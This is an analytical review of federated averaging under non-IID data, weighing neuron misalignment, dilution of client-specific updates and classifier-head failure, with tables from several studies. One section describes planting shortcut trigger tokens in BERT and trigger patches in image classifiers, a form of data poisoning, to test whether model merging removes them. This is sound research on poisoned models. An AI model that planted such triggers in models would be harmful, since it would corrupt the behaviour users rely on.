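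Zexi Li and colleagues found that averaging can reduce accuracy even when networks share a starting point. They trained pairs of networks from the same initial weights, changing only the order of the training examples, and averaged each pair once at the end. For a digit classifier with five hidden layers, the average scored 59.4%, with large differences between runs. After weight matching, which reorders one network's neurons to align with the other's, the average scored 96.9%, about the same as such networks score individually. This recovery is good evidence that corresponding neurons had ended up in different positions in the two networks. For a ResNet20, matching raised the score only from 36.1% to 53.7%.

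A trained starting point doesn't guarantee a good average either. Zexi Li and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, starting from ImageNet-trained weights. The copies scored 65.3% individually, but the model made by averaging their weights scored 11.9%, barely better than guessing. These figures don't show whether neurons changed places or what they detect. The loss of variance that Jordan and colleagues describe could also contribute to the drop.

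Xin-Chun Li and colleagues noted that earlier papers had asserted that neurons get reordered in FedAvg without measuring it, and tried to estimate how much reordering happens. They gave clients nearly IID data (α = 10) and shuffled some neurons during local training. On CIFAR-10, shuffling about 3.8% of each client's neurons lowered accuracy to the level FedAvg reaches on highly non-IID data (α = 0.1).

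This shows that averaging is very sensitive to the order of neurons, but not that 3.8% of neurons are out of place in ordinary FedAvg. The figure is the amount of shuffling that would explain the loss if shuffling were the only cause. If the loss had another cause, the true figure could be zero.

They also compared the global model with a client's copy more directly, by recording each neuron's activations on 500 test images and looking for the best pairing between the two networks' neurons. With position-aware neurons, a neuron's best match was more often in the same position. The method should do this, but the measurement may favour it, because the position factors scale the activations in the same way in both networks. This makes neurons in the same position look more alike even if what they detect hasn't changed.

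### Neurons with no counterpart

Matching can correct differences in neuron order, but it can't supply a detector that a client never learned. Suppose client A again computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), but client B has learned ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃). The best matching pairs the two neurons that take x₁ as input, so averaging preserves ReLU(x₁). The remaining two neurons take different inputs, and their output weights of −1 and 1 average to 0. The merged network therefore computes only ReLU(x₁), and no other ordering would recover both functions.

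Adding a neuron would help, because the server could then keep separate neurons for x₂ and x₃. If it averages each weight only over the clients that have that neuron, the global model computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₃). FedMA adds filters to handle this situation. In the VGG-9 experiment, the global model was 11% larger than a client's network. The first convolutional layer grew from 32 filters to 47, the second from 64 to 79, and the later ones from 128 to 143 and from 256 to 271. Each layer gained 15 filters, one for every client after the first. The matching procedure itself may have set this number, since the number of unmatched filters would probably vary from layer to layer if it depended on the clients' data.

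Forcing neurons to match could be worse than leaving them alone. Yu and colleagues warn that when clients hold different classes, their neurons may not be fully matchable, and pairing them by numerical similarity can badly damage the model. Low circuit overlap (IoU) doesn't show whether clients have the same detector in different channels or different detectors altogether.

If reordering caused most of the loss from label skew, methods that keep neurons in order should bring accuracy on skewed data close to accuracy on even data. The results on CIFAR-10 are mixed:

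| Network | Method | Even data | Skewed data | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-9 | FedAvg | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| VGG-9 | Fed² | 90% | 83% | 7 |
| MobileNet | FedAvg | 85% | 67% | 18 |
| MobileNet | Fed² | 91% | 86% | 5 |
| Small convolutional network | FedAvg | 65.4% | 57.5% | 7.9 |
| Small convolutional network | FedPFN | 66.9% | 62.2% | 4.7 |
| ResNet20 | FedAvg | 73.4% | 50.9% | 22.5 |
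| ResNet20 | FedPFN | 73.7% | 51.4% | 22.3 |

In the experiments with skewed data, Fed² gave each client three of the ten classes, and FedPFN used α = 0.1. Only MobileNet, a compact image classifier, lost much less with alignment. Alignment improved VGG-9 on both kinds of data, but the network lost slightly more when the data became skewed. FedPFN hardly changed the loss for ResNet20. A variant that trains half the weights first and then the other half did better on ResNet20 but still lost 17.6 points. Either these methods leave many neurons out of order, or most of the loss in these networks has another cause.

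A cleaner test would average the same client copies from one round of FedAvg twice, once as they are and once after matching their neurons, with the network and training unchanged. Any difference in accuracy would then come from neuron order. The same test could be run on circuits. Both versions of the study by Haseeb and colleagues propose aligning circuits before averaging, but neither tests it, and no later study seems to have done so. With one class per client, it isn't obvious what the server would align, because a client trained without ship images has no ship circuit to match.

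## The case that averaging keeps what clients share and loses the rest

Averaging dilutes a detector that only one client has learned, even when the clients' neurons are matched. Suppose K models start from the same weights and then train separately. The server's average is the starting weights plus the average of the K updates. A change that s of the models make therefore shrinks to s/K of its size, so it keeps its full strength if all K models make it and shrinks to 1/K if only one does. Most of the evidence that this affects what a network can do comes from research on model merging.

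### How a diluted shortcut loses

In a hypothetical example, six models classify film reviews, and one has learned a shortcut that adds 3 to the "positive" score when a review contains the word "popcorn". In one such review, the rest of the text adds 1 to the "negative" score in all six models. The model with the shortcut classifies the review as positive, by 3 to 1. Averaging the six models reduces the shortcut's contribution to 3/6, or 0.5, but leaves the negative score at 1, so the averaged model classifies the review as negative.

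The shortcut weakens gradually as the average includes more models, but the answer changes abruptly. With two models, the shortcut adds 1.5 and determines the answer. With three there is a tie, and with four the shortcut adds only 0.75 and is outweighed.

This arithmetic depends on effects adding linearly, so that halving a change in the weights halves its effect on the score. That is most plausible when training makes small changes to a network that already works. It is less accurate for a path through several new connections, whose effect shrinks faster.

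### Planted shortcuts in language models

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested this by fine-tuning the language model BERT-base on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They used special tokens to plant shortcuts. Under one rule, a review containing token 0 was negative and a review containing token 1 was positive, regardless of what the reviewer wrote. Under another, the label depended on which of the two tokens came first. Under a third, token 0 or 1 determined the label only if a separate context token was also present.

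They relabelled only part of the training data this way, about a fifth the size of the rest, so the models also had to learn to recognise sentiment. They trained each model until it scored over 95% on test reviews labelled by its rule. A model that ignored the tokens would score about 50% on those reviews, because the labels had nothing to do with the rest of the text.

Zaman and colleagues then tested models at steps along the straight line between two models' weights. In the first pair, one model had learned the order rule and the other the context rule. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed high along the whole line, but both shortcuts disappeared near the midpoint. To test whether averaging also destroys shared shortcuts, they trained another pair in which both models learned the context rule and each also learned a rule of its own. At the midpoint, the averaged model kept the shared rule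 with a small drop in accuracy and mostly lost the other two.

They also averaged six models, each with a different shortcut. Accuracy on all six shortcuts fell to around chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews was slightly higher than for the individual models. A single model trained on the pooled data lost only a few of the shortcuts, so mixing the data can't explain the loss.

A score at chance shows that the averaged model no longer follows the rule, but not that the weights behind the rule are gone.

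### Measuring how much remains

A memorisation test gives a better idea of how much is left. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which all four copies shared. They measured memorisation with a ratio that compares how well a model predicted an article with how well the original GPT-2 did. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and lower ratios mean more memorisation.

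The logarithm of this ratio is roughly the difference in loss between the two models, which makes it possible to check the results against the 1/K rule. The third column below gives the share of a single model's advantage that was left after averaging:

| Models averaged | Ratio on unshared articles | Advantage left | 1/K | Ratio on shared articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
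| 2 | 0.48 | 47% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 28% | 33% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 18% | 25% | 0.24 |

Memory of the unshared articles fades a little faster than simple dilution predicts, while memory of the shared ones hardly fades. But even the average of four models retains a clear trace of the unshared articles. Its ratio is 0.76 on articles that only one copy was trained on, compared with about 1.3 on new articles, which it predicts worse than the original GPT-2 does.

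Zaman and colleagues also tested social bias, using tweets with known authors. In one training set, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. In the other, young people wrote those same shares. They measured bias as the difference in how often a model predicted each label for the two groups. Merging the models trained on these sets reduced the age gap from 0.185 to 0.063 and the gender gap from 0.122 to 0.047, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The largest reduction, 68%, was in a related measure of age bias that compares error rates. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of merging, because Zaman and colleagues chose each model's weight by looking at the bias scores.

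Training on the pooled tweets worked almost as well, with an age gap of 0.099 and a gender gap of 0.033. Pooling alone weakens this kind of bias. If the two sets are the same size, men write 65% of the positive tweets in the pooled data instead of 80%. But the planted token rules are just as reliable after pooling, which is why the pooled model learned most of them.

### Which weights carry what

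To explain their results, Zaman and colleagues looked at which weights each model relied on. They estimated the Fisher information of every weight, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's prediction. If aᵢ and bᵢ are weight i's shares of the total in two models, their measure of overlap works out as

overlap = √(a₁b₁) + √(a₂b₂) + √(a₃b₃) + …

The overlap is 1 if both models rely on every weight to the same degree and 0 if no weight matters to both. Reviews whose shortcut tokens pointed to the opposite label from the text isolated the shortcuts. In two pairs of models, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for ordinary sentiment, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the shortcuts, which differed between the models in each pair.

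They conclude that distinct sets of weights handle unshared knowledge. That conclusion seems too strong, because an overlap of 0.68 is much closer to 1 than to 0, and there is no baseline for two unrelated skills. Dilution also doesn't require separate weights, because averaging shrinks one model's change to a weight regardless of what else that weight is used for.

### Planted patches in image classifiers

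Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where it scored 61.3%. They then trained copies of it on the same photographs, with a 5 × 5 pixel patch that indicated the class added to half of them. One copy's patch was in the top left corner and indicated the class by its colour. Another's was in the bottom right and used a noise pattern.

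The first copy scored 98.6% on test images with the colour patch. The average of the two copies scored 65.0% on these images and 60.9% on images with no patch, so the patch added 4 points instead of 38. When both copies had learned the colour patch, their average scored 96.7%.

The average contained half of the first copy's update but kept only about a tenth of the gain in accuracy. We would expect this if, in most images, the patch's contribution to the score had shrunk below the evidence for other classes. The drop in accuracy therefore overstates how much of an unshared mechanism averaging has removed.

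In another version, Hess and colleagues trained a single copy on the colour patch and then on the noise patch, and averaged its weights from the two stages. The averaged network scored 79.7% on the colour patch. The copy had kept some of its response to colour in the second stage, so the two sets of weights had more in common.

A third version is closest to federated learning, because each copy trained on different photographs. The starting network trained on one third of the data, and each copy trained on another third. When the copies did not share the colour patch, accuracy with the patch fell from 91.0% to 54.7% after averaging, compared with 43.2% without a patch. When they shared it, accuracy after averaging was still 90.2%.

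Coloured squares and invented tokens are much simpler than a ship detector. Even if only one client has ship photographs, it builds its detector partly from edges and textures that every client needs, and averaging should preserve those. Still, the results fit the only circuit experiment in which FedAvg clients had a class in common. The shared class kept a stable circuit and the others failed.

### Shared signal and client noise

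Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory*, proved a version of the dilution argument for FedAvg itself. In their model, one part of each input contains a signal that indicates the label, and the other contains random noise, like the background of a photograph. A network can get its training examples right by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each example, but only the signal helps with new examples.

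The analysis treats each neuron's weights as a sum of its random starting values, an amount of each signal and an amount of each example's noise, and tracks these amounts during training. A client's local training changes only the amounts for its own signal and its own examples. If all K clients have the same signal, they all increase that signal's amount, and averaging keeps the increase. Each example's noise belongs to one client, so averaging divides that client's change by K. FedAvg therefore slows memorisation of noise relative to learning of the signal.

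How much this helps a client depends on χ, the number of clients (including itself) that have the same signal. When the exponent below is large enough, the error on new examples is at most

exp(−c · (χ²/K) · n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d))

where n is the number of examples per client, ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal, σ is the strength of the noise, d is the number of input dimensions and c is a constant. For a client training alone, the factor χ²/K is absent. With 20 clients, this factor is 20 if all of them share the signal, 1.25 if five do and 0.05 if the client is the only one. By this formula, FedAvg beats training alone only for signals that more than √K clients share, which means at least 5 clients out of 20 or 11 out of 100.

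The proof relies on strong assumptions: all clients have equally strong signals and the same amount of data, different signals are at right angles to each other, and the number of dimensions is very large compared with the number of examples. The network has two layers, and only the first is trainable. Clients differ in what indicates a label. Most importantly for label skew, every client has examples of both labels, so the theory doesn't cover a client with no examples of a class, such as ships.

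Huang and colleagues also tested FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with label skew. With a Dirichlet α of 0.8, FedAvg reached 33.1% accuracy, compared with 38.6% for clients training alone. When the server gave each client its own average, with more weight on similar clients, accuracy rose to 60.5%. This fits the theory, but the gain could also come from each model adapting to its client's mix of classes.

### When a rare feature survives one average

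Dilution doesn't always change the answer. In *Provable Benefits of Local Steps in Heterogeneous Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Bao, Crawshaw and Liu (2024) study a model with K features, each held by an equal share of the clients. Some features also appear weakly, with the opposite sign, in other clients' data.

They first consider a server that averages the clients' gradients after every step. Suppose the clients that hold a feature push it up with a strength of 1, while ten groups of clients each push it down with a strength of 0.1. The average push is (1 − 10 × 0.1)/K = 0, so the network never learns the feature. Instead, it memorises the noise in the examples from the clients that hold the feature, and does little better than guessing on new data from them. A client that trains alone for many steps learns the feature, because the upward push is much stronger in its own data.

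Bao and colleagues prove that, in a variant with far weaker opposite signs, the clients can train to the end on their own, the server can average them once, and the averaged model still classifies new examples from every client correctly. This is compatible with dilution. Averaging weakens each feature by a factor of about K, but their theory lets K grow only very slowly with the size of the problem and ignores factors of K's size. The test examples also contain almost no evidence against the right answer. In the popcorn example, a shortcut diluted to 0.5 would still outweigh opposing evidence of 0.1.

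A CIFAR-10 experiment tested the benefit of local training using eight clients with different mixes of classes. The task was to predict whether the class number was odd or even, so every client had both labels in equal proportion. On the more uneven of two splits, without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images), accuracy was 77.7% with averaging after every step and 81.3% with averaging after every 32 steps.

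### Averaging once and averaging every round

Merging happens once, but a federated client gets the average back and trains on it again. If one of six clients has the popcorn shortcut and takes part in every round, it can restore the shortcut to its full strength of 3 each time. If the other five don't change the shortcut, its strength in the global model is 0.5 after one round, 0.92 after two and 1.26 after three. By then it outweighs the opposing evidence of 1, and it keeps growing towards 3.

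The other clients may not leave it alone, however. If their training removes a fraction f of the shortcut in every round, its strength settles at

3/(1 + 5f)

It settles at 2 and wins when f = 0.1, but settles at 0.86 and loses when f = 0.5. What happens to an unshared mechanism under FedAvg therefore depends on how quickly its owner rebuilds it and how quickly the other clients weaken it. Under label skew they may weaken it quickly, because training on data with no ships pushes down the score for "ship".

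Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found this opposition between local training and averaging in real data. They trained small networks on US census records from 51 clients, one for each state plus Puerto Rico, to predict outcomes such as income. They measured bias as the difference between groups in how often a model gave a favourable prediction. Training on the most biased client's data increased the model's bias and averaging then reduced it, while the reverse happened for the least biased client. Over many rounds, the bias of a few clients spread to the global model. In some experiments, much of this bias came from about 6% of the parameters, and by rescaling them, Chang and Shokri could lower the bias to 0.05 or raise it to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

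This is nearly the opposite of what Zaman and colleagues found when they merged biased models once. In the income task, the gap between men and women with the same true outcome was 0.146 for clients training alone, 0.177 for a model trained on the pooled data and 0.198 for FedAvg. But in the employment task, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.374 for clients alone to 0.237 with FedAvg, about the same as with pooled data. The states may also share some of the same biases, in which case averaging would preserve them without clients having to relearn them.

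Studies of memorisation also give little reason to expect client-specific content to fade steadily. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much client text a 3-billion-parameter model memorised during federated training on summarisation. One of its two measures was 0.43% after one round, 0.34% after three and 0.47% after five. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that federated training generally led to less memorisation than training on pooled data, though slightly more for one model, Llama 2 7B. Dilution may therefore reduce what a model retains from a single client without removing more of it in every round.

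In theory, repeated rounds of averaging can recover much. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) cites proofs that FedAvg converges to a global optimum when the network has far more parameters than it needs. A network that fits every client's training data must have learned something from each client, but it may have memorised a client's examples instead of keeping the mechanism that the client first learned.

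### Shortcuts and rare classes

Zaman and colleagues present forgetting as a way to remove biases and private data. Hess and colleagues point out that whether forgetting is good or bad depends on what the model forgets. Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small mark on the images of its sickest patients, and its copy of the model learns to rely on the mark. Another hospital is the only one that treats a certain rare disease, and its copy learns to recognise it. Averaging these two copies with those of eight other hospitals reduces both changes to a tenth of their size, because the reduction depends only on how many clients made a change and not on whether the change is worth keeping.

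Retraining doesn't separate them either, since each hospital rebuilds whatever helps on its own data. But retraining favours clients that take part often. Suppose the hospital with the rare disease joins only every tenth round, and the others weaken its detector by 10% in each of the nine rounds in between. When that hospital next trains, 39% of its last contribution is left.

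## The case that averaging preserves features the classifier cannot use

An averaged network can fail on a class even though the layers before its classification head still separate that class from the others. The most direct evidence that this happens under FedAvg comes from *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, the revised version of the study by Haseeb and colleagues, presented at the ICML 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. When data was split most unevenly among clients, the global model classified 43% of photographs correctly and recognised none of the cats. A new linear classifier trained on the same network's features classified 65% correctly.

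### Training and pruning

Haseeb and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They trained a plain convolutional network (CNN) with three layers of 64, 128 and 256 channels, and ResNet10, which had four blocks, each with a connection that adds the block's input to its output. Ten clients trained for 100 rounds and made five passes through their own data in each round. The data were either IID or split with a Dirichlet α of 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05. Unlike in standard FedAvg, the server gave every client the same weight, regardless of how many images the client held.

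Each client also pruned its copy while training it. The share of weights forced to zero rose steadily during the first half of a client's training steps and then stayed at its maximum:

share of zeros at step t = 99.9% × min(t / T, 1)

Here T is half the number of steps the client takes in one round. A client with 5,000 images takes 100 steps, so T is 50. After 25 steps, half of its weights are zero, and from step 50 onwards only the largest 0.1% remain. The schedule restarts from zero each round, so deleted weights can grow back. Gao and colleagues pruned only once, over the first half of the whole training run.

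Another rule keeps at least four weights in every filter, so that no channel goes dead. Gao and colleagues found that this rule made their models slightly worse, and they suspected it might keep some useless neurons alive. In the CNN it probably overrides the 99.9% target. The three layers have 448 filters, so at least 1,792 weights survive. If the filters are the usual 3 × 3, the layers contain about 370,000 weights, and the target would leave only 370. The true share of zeros would then be about 99.5%, which was also the highest level in the first version of the study.

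The global model is less sparse than the clients' copies, because a weight in the average is nonzero if any client has kept it.

### Searching for a circuit

Haseeb and colleagues controlled each channel's on-off switch with a gate, which is an adjustable number g that starts at 2. The channel is on while g is above zero. Such a switch is hard to train because a tiny change in g usually has no effect at all. The search therefore switches channels fully on or off when it runs the network, but it calculates how to adjust the gates as if each switch were a smooth curve, σ(g), that rises from 0 to 1. Over 300 steps, it tries to minimise

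loss = classification error + 0.01 × (σ(g₁) + σ(g₂) + σ(g₃) + …)

The second part adds a penalty of between 0.005 and 0.01 for each channel whose gate is open, and almost none for a channel whose gate is far below zero. A channel is therefore worth keeping if it reduces the classification error by 0.05, but not if it reduces it by only 0.002. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of gate but looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed error on a choice between two answers.

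The search used about 1,000 training images per class, drawn from the whole dataset rather than the client's own share. This made it possible to look for a ship circuit even in the copy of the model belonging to a client that had no ship images. The average overlap between clients includes such cases.

### Circuits that differ but still work

On CIFAR-10 with the CNN, the average overlap (IoU) between circuits for the same class was as follows:

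| Circuits compared | IID clients | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One client's circuits in consecutive rounds | about 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Two clients' circuits in the same round | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| A client's circuit and the global model's | 0.85 | 0.55 |

At α = 0.05, circuits in the final global model averaged 37 channels. Two circuits of that size share about 33 channels at an IoU of 0.80 and about 23 at 0.45. Two random sets of 37 channels out of 448 would have an IoU of only about 0.04. So clients with very different data still used many of the same channels for a class.

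Haseeb and colleagues conclude from the first row that unstable local training is not the cause of FedAvg's poor accuracy. The first and last rows together suggest that local training restores much of what averaging changes in each round. At α = 0.05, each client starts a round from a global model whose circuits overlap with its own by only 0.55, and ends the round with circuits that overlap by 0.9 with those it had at the end of the previous round.

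They also point out that the global model's circuits resembled the clients' circuits more closely than the clients' circuits resembled each other. They take this as a sign that averaging keeps part of each client's structure instead of turning it into noise. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average is usually closer to each of its components than the components are to each other. The resemblance also doesn't show whether the circuits work.

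For that, they tested the circuits found in the global model after the last round. These are six of the ten classes at α = 0.05:

| Class | Channels in the circuit | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the circuit | Accuracy without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 41 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Deer | 32 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Aeroplane | 43 | 0.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 30 | 20.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
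| Ship | 36 | 81.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Bird | 42 | 82.1% | 100.0% | 28.0% |

The complete network misclassified every cat and deer, but a circuit of 41 of its channels labelled every cat correctly, and a circuit of 32 labelled every deer correctly. If these circuits distinguish cats and deer from other animals, which a high score on one class can't establish alone, then averaging left working mechanisms that the complete network did not use. Removing a circuit is informative only for classes that the complete network could recognise. Removing the ship circuit cut accuracy on ships from 81% to zero, so the rest of the network had no substitute, but accuracy on cats was zero before and after removal.

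On CIFAR-10, ResNet10 also recognised no cats and almost no deer, yet its circuits for these classes scored 97.5% and 99.9%. The failures were much milder on Fashion-MNIST, where no class fell below 40% in either network. The puzzle of a perfect circuit for a class the network never recognised therefore comes only from CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST networks also had more redundancy. The CNN still recognised 86% of ankle boots after the researchers removed its circuit for them.

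### A new classifier on the same features

The linear probe doesn't depend on finding a circuit. Haseeb and colleagues trained one for each global model, using the full training set, and compared it with the head the network had learned under FedAvg:

| Network and data | Own head, IID | Own head, α = 0.05 | Probe, IID | Probe, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 68.3% | 43.1% | 68.5% | 64.7% |
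| ResNet10, CIFAR-10 | 59.7% | 34.2% | 54.0% | 49.4% |
| CNN, Fashion-MNIST | 90.9% | 76.7% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| ResNet10, Fashion-MNIST | 89.7% | 72.4% | 86.5% | 83.4% |

The networks trained on uneven data were 14 to 26 points less accurate than those trained on IID data when they used their own heads, but only 1 to 5 points less accurate with new classifiers. In all four cases, the features still contained most of the information needed to tell the classes apart. Haseeb and colleagues also recovered part of the lost accuracy by retraining the existing head on just 200 labelled images.

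The IID result for the CNN on CIFAR-10 is a useful control. The probe and the network's own head scored almost the same, so training a new classifier does not raise accuracy by itself, but it helps when something is wrong with the old one.

Under IID data, the ResNet probe scored 54.0% on CIFAR-10, below the original head's 59.7%. The original head is also a linear classifier on the same activations, so a fully trained probe should be able to match it, at least on the training data. The probe's training may have stopped too early, since its learning rate was a tenth of the clients'. If so, its scores understate what the features contain, and the damage to the backbone could be even smaller than the table suggests.

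The probe's large gains over the network's own head appeared only under the most severe skew. With ResNet10 on CIFAR-10, the probe was 3.3 points worse than the head at α = 0.5, 0.4 points better at α = 0.2, and 15 points better at α = 0.05. On Fashion-MNIST, the CNN's own head was still within 1.5 points of the probe at α = 0.2. An unusable head may therefore be a problem mainly in federations where most clients see only one or two classes.

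### One dictionary for two networks

A probe shows that features separate the classes, but two networks could do this with different features. Haseeb and colleagues therefore used a universal sparse autoencoder to compare the network trained on IID data with the one trained at α = 0.05. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to find concepts that several image models share.

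In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns one network's activations into a list of candidate features, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from that list. The universal version gives each network its own encoder and decoder but makes them all use the same list of entries, or dictionary. With two networks, one training step works like this:

1. The method picks one of the networks at random and encodes its activations for a batch of images. Call the resulting list Z.
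2. Each network's decoder tries to reconstruct that network's activations for the same images from Z.
3. The method adds up the reconstruction errors and adjusts the chosen network's encoder and decoder to reduce the total.

If the second network's decoder is D₂ and its activations are A₂, its reconstruction error is the size of A₂ − Z·D₂, even when Z came from the first network. An entry of Z that is active for dog faces in the first network therefore helps reconstruct the second network's activations only if something in the second network also responds to dog faces. Training pushes each entry towards a meaning that works for both networks.

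For the CNN on CIFAR-10, 2,021 of the 2,048 entries (99%) were active in both networks, but the criterion is loose. Haseeb and colleagues counted an entry as shared if it was noticeably active in each network somewhere in the test images, even if not for the same images. An entry that responded to dogs in one network and to grass in the other would count.

Thasarathan and colleagues used two stricter measures. Firing entropy is highest when an entry is active equally often in every model. The proportion of joint activations is the share of an entry's activations in one model that coincide with activations in all the other models on the same part of the same image. If an entry is active for 100 images in each of two networks, but only five of those images are the same, its firing entropy is 1, the maximum, while its proportion of joint activations is 5%. In their comparison of three large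 image models, more than 1,000 of 6,144 entries had maximum entropy, but joint activations made up only 27% to 34% of the total, depending on the model. Those models differed in design and training, so less overlap is expected than between two versions of the same CNN. Still, the 99% figure can't be read as the share of features that the IID and non-IID networks have in common.

The transfer test is more informative. Haseeb and colleagues encoded one network's activations, decoded them into the form the other network uses, and passed the result to the other network's head. In the sparse CNN on CIFAR-10:

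- Features from the non-IID network scored 59% with the IID network's head and 41% with their own.
- Features from the IID network scored 64% with their own head and 36% with the non-IID network's head.

The non-IID head did badly with either network's features, and the IID head did fairly well with both. The other three combinations of network and dataset showed the same pattern. For example, with ResNet10 on CIFAR-10, the non-IID features scored 55% with the IID head and 35% with their own head. That 55% is higher than the 49% the probe reached on the same backbone, which is another hint that the probe was not fully trained.

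This is good evidence that the head is a weak point. It doesn't show that the IID head could directly replace the non-IID one, because the dictionary learned to translate between the two networks by training on their responses to the same images.

### Translating the features directly

An appendix experiment shows that the IID head classifies non-IID features much more accurately after they are translated. Haseeb and colleagues first gave the head the raw non-IID features of the CIFAR-10 CNN, without any dictionary. Accuracy was 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Translating the features with a linear method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), raised accuracy to 66.3%. For ResNet10, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 50.3%.

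SVCCA compares two networks' activations on the same images and finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations rise and fall together. Suppose the IID network's first output is high for ships and its second is high for frogs, while the non-IID network has these reversed. The IID head, applied to the non-IID outputs, would mistake every ship for a frog. SVCCA would match each network's first output with the other's second, and could then reorder the non-IID outputs to match the IID head. It can also undo any rotation or rescaling of the features.

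The translated features came within two points of the IID network's own 68.3%, so a linear method could recover nearly all of that accuracy from the non-IID backbone. But this is not really separate evidence from the probe, because a linear translation followed by a linear head is also a linear classifier on the non-IID features. The probe learns that classifier from labels, while SVCCA learns the translation from the activations of a better network.

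Haseeb and colleagues interpret the jump from 12.7% to 66.3% as evidence that the non-IID features are in a coordinate system that the classification head can't use. The experiment supports this for the IID network's head, which never trained with those features. Two networks from separate training runs can have the same features in a different order, so a near-random score before translation is unsurprising. But clients trained the non-IID network's own head together with its backbone for 100 rounds, and comparing coordinates across two networks doesn't explain why that head fails.

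### The same tests without pruning

Nobody prunes 99.9% of a network's weights in ordinary federated learning, so the results could be a peculiarity of very sparse networks. Haseeb and colleagues justify the pruning partly by pointing to the "bridges" of Gao and colleagues, which are trained mappings between a sparse model and an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues call those results preliminary, however, and they trained each sparse model specifically to imitate the dense one. The better answer is a control experiment in which clients trained the CNN on CIFAR-10 without any pruning:

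| Measurement | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between clients' circuits, IID | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Overlap between clients' circuits, α = 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy with own head, IID | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with own head, α = 0.05 | 43.1% | 49.9% |
| Probe, IID | 68.5% | 74.2% |
| Probe, α = 0.05 | 64.7% | 65.8% |
| Non-IID features with IID head, through the dictionary | 59.0% | 67.6% |
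| Non-IID features with own head, through the dictionary | 40.5% | 47.7% |

A client's circuits were also about as stable from round to round as in the sparse networks, with an overlap near 0.90. The main pattern doesn't depend on pruning. Without it, clients' circuits still differ, the network's own head performs poorly, and a different classifier does much better on the same features.

The proportions are less favourable to the argument. In the sparse CNN, the loss from uneven data was 25 points with the network's own head and 4 points with the probe, so about 15% of the loss remained after replacing the classifier. In the dense CNN, the losses were 24 and 8 points, so about a third remained. The dense network is closer to what people use in practice, and by this measure its backbone was damaged more. Pruning may not explain the difference, because the dense clients also trained with a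 learning rate ten times lower.

### What the revised version concludes

*Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* concludes in its abstract that the loss of accuracy is "not fully explained by representational erasure". It attributes part of the loss to "misalignment between preserved internal structure and the final prediction pathway". This allows for some damage to the features, and the introduction mentions weakened internal structure alongside misalignment. The claim applies only to the networks and data in the study. In its appendix on dense networks, the paper goes further and calls the classification head the primary bottleneck.

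### Why the two versions disagree

Between the first version, with its conclusion of collapse, and the revised one, Haseeb and colleagues changed nearly everything about the experiments:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST |
| Networks | CNN with 3 layers and 224 channels | CNN with 3 convolutional layers and 448 channels; deeper ResNet10 |
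| Label skew | One, two or three whole classes per client | Dirichlet split, α = 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05 |
| Rounds | 10 for IID clients, 50 with three classes per client | 100 |
| Weights set to zero | 95% to 99.5% | 99.9% as the target, none in the control |
| Test of a circuit after averaging | The client's mask on the global model | A new mask found in the global model |
| Tests of the features | None | Probe, retrained head, dictionary and SVCCA |

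The change in the circuit test could explain much of the reversal on its own. In the first version, a circuit passed if the channels a client had been using still worked in the global model. In the revised version, it passed if any small set of channels in the global model worked. Suppose averaging ruins channel 12 of a client's circuit for cats, but channel 30 can take its place. The circuit would fail the first test and pass the second, although the network is the same. The second test is also easier to pass because the search adjusts the mask to the same weights it will be tested on.

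The new tests of the features also suggest that the two versions differ less in their results than in their conclusions. The first version never measured whether a new classifier could recognise the failing digits, so its networks might have passed that test too. Even in that version, Haseeb and colleagues described the case of one class per client, where the clients' masks still worked on the global model, as a preserved function with "structural drift".

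The kind of skew may also matter. With one class per client, no other client helps maintain that class's circuit, but in a Dirichlet split with α = 0.05, several clients can still hold some examples of the same class. This overlap could have protected circuits in the revised version, as it may have protected the shared class's circuit in the first version.

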